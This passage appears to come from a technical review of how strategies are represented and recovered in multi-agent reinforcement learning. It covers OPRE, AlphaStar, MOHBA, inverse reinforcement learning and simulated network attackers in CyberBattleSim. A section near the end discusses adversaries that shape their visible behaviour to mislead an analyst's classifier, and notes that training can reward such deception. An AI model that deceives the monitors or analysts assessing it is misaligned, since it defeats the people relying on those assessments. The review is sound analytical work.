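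They also tested four variants. One had OPRE's mixture of options but learned them from reward in the ordinary way. Another let the policy's training signal reach q. The third was a flat agent that also had to predict the opponent's inventory, and the fourth had OPRE's divided value function without its divided policy. All four performed much worse than OPRE. The failure of the plain mixture matters most for the two-level description, because it suggests that 16 options are of little use unless something outside the agent determines what they are for.

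In a tournament of about 20 million games, the 120 agents from the four designs played one another and the pure strategies. The top 16 were all OPRE agents, including three of the mix PG variant. No single agent dominated, since most OPRE agents beat some of the others and lost to the rest. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that this diversity may have helped OPRE generalise, because each agent met more kinds of play in training. If so, part of OPRE's advantage comes from its training partners rather than from how it chooses a strategy during a game. Training every design against the same mixed population would help separate the two effects.

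### What OPRE's options came to mean

The design sets the purpose of z but not the meaning of each value. To find out what the values mean, Vezhnevets and colleagues took one agent and put all the weight on a single option for a whole game. They played 100 games for each of the 16 options against each pure strategy, for a total of 4,800. They recorded the length of each game and the agent's reward, what it collected, how often it tagged and how long it watched the opponent.

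Three of OPRE's options focused on scissors, rock and paper respectively. Another made the agent tag its opponent, and several included a lot of scouting. The options overlapped more than the design might suggest, as one both scouted and gathered paper, and another largely duplicated it. The resource options are strategies in the two-level sense, while tagging is closer to tactics, so OPRE's upper layer contains both.

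In one recorded game, OPRE crossed the grid to where the rocks should have been while its opponent was collecting them. As soon as OPRE could see that area, its upper layer sharply changed the weights on its options, and OPRE went to gather paper and tagged the opponent. This fits the intended account of scouting, inference and response very well, but it is a single game that the researchers chose to show.

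An analyst would have to repeat the labelling for every newly trained agent, because OPRE's training doesn't tie particular values to particular resources. The value that means "gather rock" in one agent could mean something else in another.

### Whether the advantage held in later tests

Melting Pot is a collection of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners and opponents. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) argue in *Melting Pot 2.0* that without such tests researchers can mistake overfitting to familiar players for progress. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which includes Running With Scissors, and compares OPRE with two general-purpose flat agents, A3C and V-MPO.

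Leibo and colleagues also trained "exploiters", A3C agents that learn directly on one test and give a rough idea of the best possible score. The scoring divides inventories by their total instead of their length, so the figures below can't be compared with the earlier ones.

| Opponent | A3C | V-MPO | OPRE | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts and counters pure strategies | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
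| One pure strategy, drawn at random | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Always rock | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Always paper | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Always scissors | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

OPRE kept its lead over the flat agents, but it earned only 8% to 18% of what the exploiters did against the three fixed strategies. It still came out ahead against all three, which is hard to do without responding to the opponent. A player that always gathered paper, for example, would beat rock but lose to scissors.

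The exploiters show how much it matters to guess the opponent's strategy. An exploiter that always faces rock has nothing to infer and can learn to gather paper. When the opponent's strategy varied from game to game, the exploiter earned nothing, even though it had trained on that same test. Leibo and colleagues attribute such failures to the opponents' strength. They say that agents that train against one another have an easier start because their opponents improve along with them.

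OPRE generalised best in the original five-player arena, but not in an eight-player version of the game. In the larger game it scored at most 0.01 against any of the five sets of opponents, while V-MPO reached 0.09 and did better than OPRE against four of the five. The exploiters reached 0.66, so much higher scores were possible.

Across all 21 games, V-MPO ranked first on average, OPRE second and A3C third. In one test of King of the Hill, a team game about holding territory, V-MPO scored 628 and OPRE scored −942, close to the −991 of an agent that acted at random. OPRE did best of the three in most tests of a cooperative game about running chemical reactions, and in one of them it scored 166 to V-MPO's 118. Leibo and colleagues trained each design only once per game and used the settings from the original publications without further tuning. OPRE's settings came from Running With Scissors,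 so it is unsurprising that its clearest competitive advantage was in that game.

*marl-jax* (2023) presents a software framework for training several agents together and compares OPRE with IMPALA, another general-purpose method. Its results are also mixed. In one Melting Pot game other than Running With Scissors, OPRE scored 126 to IMPALA's 109 in one test but did slightly worse in the other two. Together, these results support using OPRE in games where the main difficulty is identifying and countering a hidden choice, but they don't show that a strategic layer helps in competitive games generally.

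### Fast and slow networks in capture the flag

A designer can also separate the layers by speed, without deciding what each one represents. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played in teams on randomly generated maps, received only the screen image and game points, and reached human-level performance.

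Each capture-the-flag agent has two recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The fast network updates at every step and the slow one less often. The slow network sets an expectation for an internal variable, the fast network revises it using the latest observation, and training penalises a large gap between the expectation and the revision. OPRE also penalises disagreement between two estimates, but one of its estimates uses information from the opponent's side. Both networks in the capture-the-flag agent work from what the agent itself has observed, so the penalty doesn't make the slow network represent an opponent or a plan.

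An analyst can learn from the design only which part of the agent changes slowly. To learn what the agent's internal states contained, Jaderberg and colleagues had to test whether a simple classifier could read facts about the game from them, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag. They found that the states encoded this kind of high-level knowledge. They also identified recognisable behaviours, including following teammates and defending.

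An agent that knows its teammate has the flag could escort the teammate or stay at home to defend, so knowing who has the flag doesn't settle its strategy. The analysis shows that information needed for a high-level choice is present, but not whether the slow network makes that choice. The agents might also hold a lasting preference in the internal reward signal that each learned to supplement the rare reward for winning. Rucker and colleagues' scheme places strategy in the reward function, so under that scheme the signal is as good a place to look for strategy as the slow network.

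### AlphaStar's strategy from human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft II, has a strategic label that people can read from the start. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, write its policy as

π(a_t | s_t, z)

where s_t contains everything the agent has observed and done since the start of the game. Here z is a statistic that summarises a strategy from a human game. One example is a build order, the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. StarCraft players already discuss strategy in these terms, so nobody has to work out what the numbers mean.

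AlphaStar's strategy statistic, z, comes from human data rather than from observing the opponent. Unlike the situation and the action, z has no time index in the formula. During some of its training, AlphaStar earned extra reward for following the strategy that z described. At other times it trained without z and could choose its own approach. z is therefore an instruction from outside rather than a decision AlphaStar makes during the game. If AlphaStar scouts the opponent and adapts, its actions change but z stays the same.

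DeepMind (2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server and reached Grandmaster level with all three races, so a policy with a readable strategy input can play very well. The ranking doesn't measure how closely AlphaStar followed that input. To check that, an analyst would have to compare the build order it received with the one it carried out. A build order also leaves out much of what a person would call strategy, such as whether an early army is meant to attack or to scare the opponent into defending.

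Some of Melting Pot's own test opponents choose their strategy in a more readable way. When a behaviour was hard to train with a single reward, Leibo and colleagues trained a network to pursue different goals and then wrote a short program to choose among them. In one game, such an opponent cleans a river only if other players are cleaning it. Anyone who can read the program can tell why the opponent changed its goal, but the opponent cannot invent a strategy that its programmer left out.

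| Agent | Readable by design | What researchers have to discover |
|---|---|---|
| OPRE | The weight on each option at every step, and that options respond to kinds of opponent | What each option does |
| Capture-the-flag agent | Which network changes slowly | What the internal states represent |
| AlphaStar | The human strategy it received | How closely it follows that strategy, and how it reacts to the opponent |
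| Melting Pot's scripted opponents | The current goal and the rule that chose it | How well the network carries out the goal |

### When a latent has no ordinary name

One objection to reading strategies from an agent like OPRE is that training shaped its latent variable z to improve performance and never required it to match a strategy that a person would name. OPRE learned mixed and duplicated options even in a game with three obvious strategies, which supports this objection.

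OPRE's z can also differ from the ordinary idea of strategy in a more basic way, because the network q takes as input the opponent's side of the game at the current step. Suppose one opponent has picked up two rocks because it wants rock, and another has picked up two as a feint before switching to scissors. A person would say they were following different strategies, but if they stand in the same place and hold the same things, q gives the same output for both, since z reflects only their present situation.

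In Running With Scissors, OPRE developed options for gathering each resource, even though Vezhnevets and colleagues never gave it the names of the three strategies. Because q has to help predict returns, z must capture differences between opponents that affect the score, and in this game the largest of those differences are between rock, paper and scissors. How well z matches the opponent's strategy therefore depends on the game. If several quite different plans called for the same response, training would put little pressure on OPRE to distinguish them, and a defender who wanted to know which plan an adversary was following would learn little from z.

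AlphaStar avoids the problem by starting from human strategies, but z can then describe only strategies that people have already played. If the agent finds a new approach, z still describes the old one. With OPRE, an analyst can at least describe an unfamiliar option by running it and recording what it does.

If two options both gather paper, an analyst can give them the same label. The option that both scouts and gathers paper is harder to interpret, because a high weight on it could mean either that OPRE has identified a rock collector or that it is still scouting.

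## Recovering strategies from recorded behaviour

An analyst often has no strategic layer to inspect, because the adversary may have a flat policy or may belong to someone else, with only recordings of its behaviour available. Several methods build a two-level description from such recordings. Each method must assume what a strategy is, because behaviour alone does not determine the layers. A strategy may be a hidden variable that helps to reconstruct the agent's actions, a group of similar games, or a reward that would make the actions worthwhile.

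### How MOHBA works

Omidshafiei and colleagues call their method the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer, or MOHBA. Its input is a set of trajectories. Each trajectory τ records the situations and actions in one game. The analyst doesn't need the rewards, the agents' networks or a record of which agent played which game, and can mix games from many training runs.

MOHBA is a mixture model with latent variables at two levels. The joint latent, written here as z_J, is a short list of numbers that summarises what the whole group did in a game, such as whether the agents cooperated. Each agent i also has a local latent z_i for its own behaviour. The model treats a game as if it arose in three steps: a draw of z_J, a draw of each z_i given z_J, and then a choice of actions by each agent according to its own z_i. The probability of the group's actions a in situation s is

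π(a | s) = ∫ p(z_J) Π_i p(z_i | z_J) π_i(a_i | s, z_i) dz

where the integral runs over all the latents. Each π_i is a reconstructed policy, a network that learns to imitate one of the recorded agents. The real agent may work quite differently inside.

In this formula, the joint latent influences an agent's actions only through that agent's local latent. Omidshafiei and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that agents trained as a group usually act on their own local information after training.

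Two more networks, called encoders, read a finished game and estimate its latents. They are written q(z_J | τ) and q(z_i | τ). Training adjusts all the networks to maximise T₁ − β(T₂ + T₃), where E stands for an average over the recorded games and the latents drawn for them:

- T₁ = E[Σ_t Σ_i log π_i(a_{t,i} | s_t, z_i)] is the reconstruction term. It is high when the reconstructed policies give high probability to the actions that the agents really took.
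- T₂ = E[Σ_i KL(q(z_i | τ) ‖ p(z_i | z_J))] is the local term. It penalises local latents that would be hard to guess from the joint latent, which ties each agent's behaviour to the group's.
- T₃ = E[KL(q(z_J | τ) ‖ p(z_J))] is the joint term. It keeps the joint latents close to a prior made of eight overlapping bell-shaped clusters, which encourages games to fall into groups.

When β is 1, the whole expression is a variational lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to the recorded actions. Increasing it therefore raises the minimum for how well the model fits those actions.

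Suppose a player passes 20 forks on its way to collecting one of three resources. A model conditioned on the resource gives each step the player took a probability of 0.9, while a model without that information gives it one third. Conditioning on the resource raises the reconstruction term by 20 × ln(0.9 × 3), or about 19.9. If the three resources are equally common, recording the player's choice in the latent adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the divergence penalty, so using the latent gives a net gain of about 18.8.

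In their experiments, Omidshafiei and colleagues set β to 0.01 or 0.0001, which reduces the penalty for recording information in the latents to 0.011 or less. With so small a penalty, recording details that barely improve the reconstruction can also lower the total loss. The objective does not restrict the latents to what a person would call strategy, and the main limit on what they hold is their length of four or eight numbers.

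MOHBA also assigns only one joint latent to each game, so it can show changes from one game to the next but not within a game. If a player switched from rock to paper halfway through, MOHBA would place the whole game at a single point and would not mark when the switch happened.

### What MOHBA recovered

Omidshafiei and colleagues first checked their method in the world with three agents and three hills. They saved games at regular intervals throughout 50 training runs, collecting 25,000 trajectories. In one cluster of joint latents, all three agents headed for the top-left hill. In another, two agents went to the bottom-left hill and the third to the right-hand one. A further cluster held games from early in training, before the agents had settled on a hill. Each agent's local latents formed three prominent clusters. From these, the researchers could see which agents behaved differently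 in the two runs with similar returns.

MOHBA's joint latent, z_J, holds a good deal of information about a game's results, even though MOHBA never receives any rewards. A small classifier given only z_J assigned games to one of five classes. It was right 54% of the time when the classes stood for how spread out the agents were at the end, and 61% of the time when they stood for levels of total return. Guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the classes were equally common.

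The table compares MOHBA with a network that predicts each next action and with a version of MOHBA that has only the joint latent. The last two columns give results for a second test, a coordination game with two agents. Lower figures are better in every column.

| Method | Error in predicted actions, hills | Spread within clusters, hills | Error in predicted actions, coordination | Spread within clusters, coordination |
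|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action network | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Joint latent only | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

The second level made the reconstructed actions much more accurate but hardly changed the clusters. Some of that gain may come simply from having more numbers to work with, since each agent gets its own latent. But the second level clearly adds a way to trace a change in the group to one of its members.

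In the coordination game, two agents move in a space with two circles, A and B. Both earn a reward of 1 per step when both are in A or when one is in each circle, and nothing otherwise. Over 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others, so four combinations were possible. The joint latents formed three main clusters, one for each combination that earns reward.

Omidshafiei and colleagues used this game to follow behaviour during training. In one run, the pair settled on a combination and kept to it. In another, the joint latent alternated between two clusters, and the local latents showed that one agent was steady while its partner kept switching destinations. All the successful combinations earn the same reward, so a reward curve may not reveal these switches. However, the evidence is a plot of two example runs. The researchers did not compare the detected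 changes with changes whose timing was known, so it is unclear how often the method would miss a change or detect one that had not happened.

MOHBA's clusters can also be purely tactical. In a simulated cheetah with one agent controlling the front legs and another the back legs, two clusters differed in whether the animal ran with its body arched up or down. The local latents correctly showed that the difference was in the front legs. The aim in both cases is to run forward quickly, so these are two ways of carrying out one strategy.

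The most demanding test used agents that other people had trained and labelled. OpenAI had published snapshots of its hide-and-seek agents from successive stages of training, with a short description of their behaviour at each stage. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose four stages: "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 games of 200 steps from each, with two hiders and two seekers, shuffled the 400 games together and trained MOHBA on them without the labels. When they coloured the resulting points by label, the clusters matched the four stages well, both for individual agents and for the group. For the seekers, running and chasing was well separated from the other stages. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, perhaps because the hiders are hard to reach in both fort building and ramp defence.

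The researchers show this match only as a plot and do not report how many games fell on the right side of a boundary. The labels also describe snapshots of the agents, not individual games, so a game can be labelled as fort-building even if the agent failed to build a fort in it. Good separation therefore shows that MOHBA can tell four stages of training apart, but it may do so partly by general skill as well as by the behaviours that OpenAI's staff had named.

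### Readable descriptions of StarCraft II games

Someone still has to watch the games in each MOHBA cluster and name it. In *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022) tried to automate the description as well as the grouping. Their agents played StarCraft II combat scenarios in which a small army has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre, with two secondary targets along the way. The more valuable of the two, the Starport, gives whoever captures it aircraft that no enemy unit in the scenario can shoot down.

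The researchers recorded 1,000 games from each of three agents: a scripted expert that followed six rules in order of priority, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. They described every moment of play using 51 features chosen by hand, such as whether a target had defenders and whether ground units were advancing on it.

To compare whole games, the researchers turned each into a list of more than 4,000 numbers. For each feature of the situation, they added up its occurrences, giving more weight to early ones. For each pair of features of the agent's actions, they measured how closely one tended to follow the other, so that advancing and then retreating would differ from the reverse. An algorithm then merged similar games into clusters. The researchers chose four clusters for each agent, based on a standard score for how compact and well separated the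 clusters were. They clustered 900 games per agent and kept the rest for evaluation.

| Agent | Games in cluster | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 245 | With its path blocked and no Starport, captured a secondary target, then usually lost all its units |
| Scripted expert | 224 | Stayed put, or captured a secondary target and then waited |
| Scripted expert | 224 | Attacked the command centre along a clear path |
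| Scripted expert | 207 | Captured the Starport, then destroyed the command centre from the air |
| Trained agent | 535 | Usually tried for a secondary target, then wandered and seemed to avoid the enemy |
| Trained agent | 158 | Captured the Starport, then destroyed the command centre from the air |
| Trained agent | 2 | Too few games to interpret |
| Trained agent | 205 | Lost all its units while attacking a secondary target |

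The expert's clusters are easy to recognise, but they reflect the scenario as well as the strategy. The expert always follows the same six rules, and the scenario determines whether it attacks directly or waits. An opponent with four strategies and an opponent with one set of rules that meets four kinds of scenario could produce similar clusters. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to see how the opponent behaves when the same scenario is repeated.

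The descriptions take the form of temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Sequeira and colleagues used two templates. One links a condition C to an action A:

F(C AND X(G[0, d; r](A)))

F means "at some point", X means "from the next step", and G[0, d; r] means "for at least a share r of the steps from 0 to d". The formula is true of a game if the condition occurs at some point and the agent then performs the action for most of the following d steps. The formula uses a share r because a trained agent is rarely perfectly consistent. If it takes an action 95% of the time, a rule that it always does so is false. The other template links an action to a goal, and is true if the agent mostly performs the action until the goal is met.

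Many such statements are true of any agent. To find the informative ones, the researchers compared the share p of a cluster's games in which a statement held with the share q among the random agent's games. If p was at least as large as q, the statement scored

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

In the Starport cluster, the expert acquired aircraft in every game and the random agent did so in 5%, so the score is ln(1 / 0.05), or about 3. In the cluster where the expert mostly waited, the Starport was missing at some point in 72% of games, compared with 54% of the random agent's games, so the score is only 0.07.

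The expert's rules are known, so the statements can be checked against them, and the best-scoring ones agreed well. In the Starport cluster, the expert's aircraft attacked the command centre for a sustained period once they were available, while its ground units did nothing. In the direct-attack cluster, the statements included the absence of defenders as a condition for attacking. The descriptions of the trained agent were less coherent. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the agent's wandering was indecision rather than learned behaviour, because no statement captured it. The features may equally have lacked whatever the agent was responding to.

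They had first hoped to search for whole strategies, but there were too many possible combinations. They searched for single tactics instead and built their strategic layer by joining those that shared a feature, so that reaching one goal became the condition for the next action. They also point out that their two stages do not match, because clustering looks for patterns that run through an entire game, while the goal-directed behaviour they want to describe may occupy only part of one. Splitting games at the main decision points could help, but a random agent might never reach those points, in which case it could not serve as the comparison.

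### Inferring the reward behind a strategy

Rucker and colleagues represent an opponent's strategy as a reward function, which describes the goals the opponent appears to pursue. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from recorded behaviour by searching for one under which that behaviour would be a good choice.

Their version starts with a random reward and trains an agent to maximise it. It then compares the situations this agent reaches with those in the recording, and changes the reward to favour the ones that the recorded player reached more often than the agent did. This repeats until the two sets of situations are close. The researchers kept the reward whose agent came closest to the recording.

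The researchers tested the method on 36 simulated battles between a red and a blue force on open ground. Red always attacked head-on. The game's software controlled the individual blue fighters, but the researchers nudged them towards an assault in 12 battles, a flanking move in 13 and a retreat in 11. They described each moment by the nearest and farthest living allies and enemies, with two measures of the angles between the forces.

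A classifier then predicted blue's strategy in each of the 36 battles after training on the other 35. It was right in 72% of battles when given the recovered rewards and in 61% when given a summary of the situations blue had reached. Always answering "flank" would have been right in 36%. Both inputs therefore contained information about blue's strategy, but the difference between them is only four battles, which is weak evidence that the rewards are more informative.

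Grouping the recovered rewards without labels produced three clusters. One held 9 of the 11 retreats, and another held 20 of the 25 assaults and flanking moves. The third was a mix of the remaining seven battles, which were exactly those in which the forces had started very close together. In these battles fighters died quickly and had little time to follow any strategy. So the method separated retreating from advancing perfectly whenever blue had room to do either, but it did not separate assaults from flanking moves. The third cluster reflects a starting condition, much as the StarCraft II clusters partly reflected the scenario.

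An analyst can train a new agent on a recovered reward to predict what the opponent would do on different terrain, which a cluster label doesn't allow. Rucker and colleagues replaced one fighter in a recorded battle with an agent trained on the recovered reward. The agent's path followed the original fighter's but drifted away towards the end. They didn't test the prediction on new terrain. In their simplified simulation, the other fighters kept to their recorded paths whatever the new agent did, so it could not have learned the value of luring an enemy into a trap.

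### What people learned from high-level explanations

In all these experiments, the researchers themselves judged whether the descriptions made sense. Two other studies asked people outside the project, but they measured different things.

*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) explains an agent's behaviour through "strategic states", the situations it tends to head for. The method needs access to the agent's policy, so recordings alone are not enough. It calculates the most likely route between every pair of situations under that policy and groups situations with likely routes between them. Within each group, it chooses as strategic states the situations that many routes to other groups pass through. In a small world of four connected rooms, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly and the strategic states were the doors. For larger games, the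 method considers only situations within a few moves of the current one.

Luss and colleagues trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man, one to eat food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants saw explanations of each agent and either identified it as an eater or a hunter or said the explanation was unclear. Half of the 20 questions used strategic states, and the rest used a visual version of VIPER, an established method that summarises a policy as rules for when to take each action. After five apparent duplicates were removed, there were 32 responses from people with technical backgrounds. Participants correctly identified the agent significantly more often from strategic states than from VIPER (p = 0.01). They called fewer than 5% of the strategic-state explanations unclear, compared with more than 25% for VIPER. They also rated strategic states higher for completeness, sufficiency,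 satisfaction and understandability.

The identification task is stronger evidence than the ratings, because people can be satisfied with an explanation that has misled them. But the task is modest, since participants chose between only two agents, and someone who recognises a hunter may still be unable to predict which way it will turn next. The two kinds of explanation also looked different on the page, so the study can't show that the higher level of description was what helped.

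The other study examined believability, the extent to which players perceive an opponent as human. For *Human-like AI in Strategy Games*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, van Ham (2025) built a turn-based game in which players recruit units, compete for gold and try to destroy the opponent's tower. People played against a rule-based opponent and two layered agents, one with two levels and one with three, then answered surveys about them.

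van Ham compared humans and agents by whole-game playstyle, using measures of aggressiveness, management and exploration. Another common approach is to count how often an agent makes the same move as a human in the same position. That can mislead in both directions, because different moves may serve the same strategy and identical moves may serve different ones.

The layered agents reproduced human-like playstyles without training on human games. But a more human-like playstyle did not necessarily make an opponent more believable. Players' judgements depended more on whether the opponent seemed intelligent and fair. An agent can match the overall human balance of attack and exploration and still seem like a machine, perhaps because of individual moves that a whole-game average hides. This is also a reason not to use believability to check a strategic description, since players respond to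 much that such a description leaves out.

The most useful measure for a defender would be whether someone who has read the description can predict the adversary's next choice or pick a better response to it. Neither recognising a Pac-Man agent's purpose nor finding an opponent believable shows that they can do either.

### Clusters depend on what the analyst chose

These methods may be finding strategies that their designers built in. Sequeira and colleagues chose some of their features with the scripted expert's rules in mind, which made those rules easier to recover. They also chose their way of comparing games partly because it gave more meaningful clusters in early trials. Rucker and colleagues picked one of their estimation techniques by inspecting which rewards looked best. If either team had left out a feature such as distance to the enemy, cautious and bold opponents might have been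 grouped together.

MOHBA learns from recorded situations and actions instead of hand-picked features, but its reconstruction term and prior still affect the strategies it finds. The reconstruction term sums over every step, so a habit that lasts the whole game counts for more than a two-step decision that settles the result. In Running With Scissors, for example, the way a player walks around the grid could influence the model more than the moment it decides to tag its opponent. The prior favours clusters in the joint latents even when the behaviour varies smoothly.

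Omidshafiei and colleagues answer part of this criticism by varying their settings. The main clusters in the hill-climbing, coordination and cheetah experiments reappeared with both latent lengths and both values of β. Longer latents tended to split the cheetah's gaits into more groups, and the larger β blurred the boundaries. These results give more support to the broad divisions than to the number of strategies. The researchers kept the number of clusters in the prior at eight throughout, so they didn't test that choice.

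A more general reply is that dependence on features is harmless if the analyst says what the features are for. A defender who needs to know which target an attacker will choose has good reason to ignore how it walks. The analyst then has to test the clusters against something outside the clustering, as OpenAI's labels and the expert's known rules allowed to some extent. The claim that an agent "has four strategies" is much harder to defend when the number comes from a score for how compact the clusters are.

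### An adversary that knows the categories

All the recordings so far came from agents with no stake in how an analyst would classify them. In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) considers an opponent that anticipates the analyst's categories and shapes its visible behaviour to mislead. The paper presents a framework for reasoning about hidden causes, with cyber threat analysis as one of its cases, rather than a reinforcement learning experiment. Pareschi argues that such an opponent can plan for a hasty classification and exploit it.

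Pareschi adds that an adversary can use familiar tools in an unfamiliar combination. A method that classifies by similarity would match each tool to something known and miss what is new about the combination. A clustering method faces the same risk if its features record which actions occurred but not how they fit together. Sequeira and colleagues reduce this risk by measuring which actions follow which, but only for actions on their list.

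Under the framework, an analyst keeps several explanations open and scores how well each accounts for the evidence, allowing for causes that reinforce or weaken one another. The analyst accepts a conclusion only if its score passes a threshold, which is higher when acting on a wrong answer would do more harm. If no explanation passes, the analyst reports the competing explanations, why none passed and what evidence would distinguish them. For a mixture model, this would mean reporting that an opponent may be collecting rock or feinting, and which tile would distinguish the two.

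Even if the analyst delays judgement, an adversary that deceives consistently enough could push the wrong explanation over the threshold, and one that knows the threshold could try to keep the analyst undecided until it is too late. Pareschi's framework also assumes that the true causes, or combinations of them, are already in the analyst's library, so it too depends on the chosen features.

How likely a learned adversary is to mislead the analyst's model depends on its training. An agent that never meets the analyst earns no reward for fooling the model, and a feint usually uses up time or resources. But if a defender acts on the model's strategy labels and the adversary trains against that defender, any behaviour that produces the wrong label and draws the wrong defence earns reward. Training will then favour that behaviour even if nobody designed the agent to deceive. An analyst who plans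 to use recovered strategies in live defence would therefore need to test them on adversaries trained against that defence, not only on old recordings.

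## Explaining an attacker's training at two levels

Recordings show how a trained adversary behaves. Its developers can also watch its internal numbers change during training. Goel and colleagues built their framework for simulated network attackers around this access. They published it in May 2025 and have since revised it heavily, and the revision undercuts one of the original claims.

The framework describes the attacker's behaviour at a strategic level (exploration and the phases of an attack) and a tactical level (preferences among actions). The attacker itself is flat, meaning it isn't built with these two levels, so it has no separate strategic choice that an analyst could inspect or change.

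Goel and colleagues trained their attackers in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of an intruder spreading through a company network it has already entered. The attackers face no learning opponent, and the network does not react to them except in one experiment with changing defences. The simulator's original release also trained only attackers, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023).

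The smallest of the four networks has 12 nodes and several routes through it. The other three are chains of 22, 100 and 500 nodes, in which compromising one node gives the attacker access to the next. Goel and colleagues chose deep Q-learning after comparing six agents by reward. A version that only used its finished policy scored slightly higher, but it was no longer learning, so there was no learning to explain.

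### Exploration schedules

A deep Q-learning agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. Goel and colleagues compared two schedules for ε. "Standard exploration" starts at 0.9 and shrinks by a factor of 0.95 until it reaches 0.01. "Early exploitation" starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.005 per step until it reaches 0.9. Agents using the standard schedule earned more reward and discovered nodes sooner, and their lead was much larger in the two biggest networks.

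Goel and colleagues describe the standard agent as deliberate and driven by reconnaissance, and the other as opportunistic. But the experimenters set ε, and random actions aren't deliberate. The experiment shows that a training setting affects how well an attacker learns, which is useful to a developer, but it doesn't reveal a strategy that the attacker formed.

The names of the schedules may also be misleading. Under early exploitation, ε needs 180 increases to reach 0.9. If it increases after every action, it reaches 0.9 before the end of the first 200-action episode, and nine in ten of the agent's later actions are random. The standard agent, by contrast, has almost stopped exploring after 88 actions. If ε changes once per episode instead, the two agents have the same ε at about episode 33, and the "early exploitation" agent explores more for the rest of the 100-episode run in the largest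 network. In either case, part of the gap in reward may exist because one agent was still acting at random while the researchers counted its score.

### Early and late phases of an attack

The other half of the strategic level divides an attack into two phases by the share of nodes that the attacker has compromised. Goel and colleagues call the phase early when this share is below 0.5 and late otherwise. They interpret the early phase as cautious probing and the late phase as targeted exploitation, based on the mean cumulative reward in each. They also calculated these means with the boundary at 0.3 and at 0.7.

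| Network | Early / late, boundary at 0.3 | Early / late, boundary at 0.5 | Early / late, boundary at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 nodes | 147 / 223 | 185 / 216 | 204 / 217 |
| 22 nodes | 230 / 362 | 290 / 335 | 321 / 342 |
| 100 nodes | 271 / 529 | 335 / 501 | 392 / 458 |
| 500 nodes | 321 / 650 | 385 / 611 | 448 / 565 |

The late phase comes out ahead in all twelve comparisons, so the result does not depend on separating the phases at half the nodes compromised. But it does depend on using cumulative reward as the measure, because an attacker earns reward largely by compromising nodes, and the number of compromised nodes also defines the phases. Suppose an attacker follows one fixed routine along a chain of ten nodes and earns 10 for each. Its running total is 0 to 40 in the early phase and 50 to 100 in the late phase, although its behaviour never changes.

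The figures may instead add up only the reward earned within each phase. That would fit the two largest networks better, because their late figures fall as the boundary rises. But the late phase could still show more reward just because it lasts longer or contains more valuable nodes. In both cases, an attacker with a single strategy could produce the figures in the table.

Goel and colleagues accept part of this for the chains. The route through a chain is fixed, so behaviour can vary only in how efficiently the attacker advances, and they attribute a late slowdown to the structure of the network rather than a change of strategy. The 12-node network is the only one where the attacker can choose a route. The attacker earned 16% more there in the late phase than in the early phase, compared with 59% more in the 500-node chain. Comparing the kinds of action on either side of the boundary would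 test more directly whether probing gives way to exploitation.

The framework also uses the phases to describe how strategy changes during training. But the share of compromised nodes measures progress through an attack, and an attacker late in its training can still be early in an attack.

Goel and colleagues found the same phases when they replaced deep Q-learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly and limits the size of each adjustment. They conclude that the framework captures intrinsic properties of adversarial learning. The result shows that the pattern isn't specific to one algorithm, but it could still come from the networks, since both algorithms trained on the same ones with the same rewards.

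### Which actions the attacker comes to value

At the tactical level, Goel and colleagues average each action's Q-value over all the situations the attacker has visited, and repeat this as training goes on. The averages are low and close together early in training, but later one action stands out. This is a local action that recovers stored credentials in the 22- and 100-node chains, and a reconnaissance probe in the 12- and 500-node networks. Goel and colleagues interpret the result in the largest network as a strategy of gaining visibility before going deeper.

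These averages make a good training log because they show a developer when the agent's preferences form and which actions it has stopped choosing. In the 12-node network, for example, five actions kept negative values.

Inferring a strategy from average values is less reliable, because the agent chooses actions by their values in its current situation. Suppose a probe is worth 10 in every situation, while a credential action is worth 12 in half of them and 0 in the rest. The probe has the higher average value, 10 against 6, but the agent chooses the credential action in half of the situations.

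Q-values also count later rewards. Goel and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so a probe that earns nothing and leaves the attacker in a position worth 20 has a Q-value of 19. A high average may therefore mean that reconnaissance makes later gains possible. It may equally mean that probing gives up little reward in positions where the attacker was going to do well anyway.

### Prioritised replay as a signal

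Deep Q-learning stores its experiences and trains on samples from the store. Each experience consists of a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. Standard replay samples them evenly, whereas prioritised replay favours those with large TD errors. With the settings that Goel and colleagues used, the usual formula gives experience i the probability

P(i) = (|δ_i| + 0.01)^0.6 / Σ_j (|δ_j| + 0.01)^0.6

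where δ_i is its TD error and the sum runs over the whole store. An experience with an error of 9 comes up about 3.7 times as often as one with an error of 1. A separate correction shrinks the updates from experiences that come up often, to offset some of the bias.

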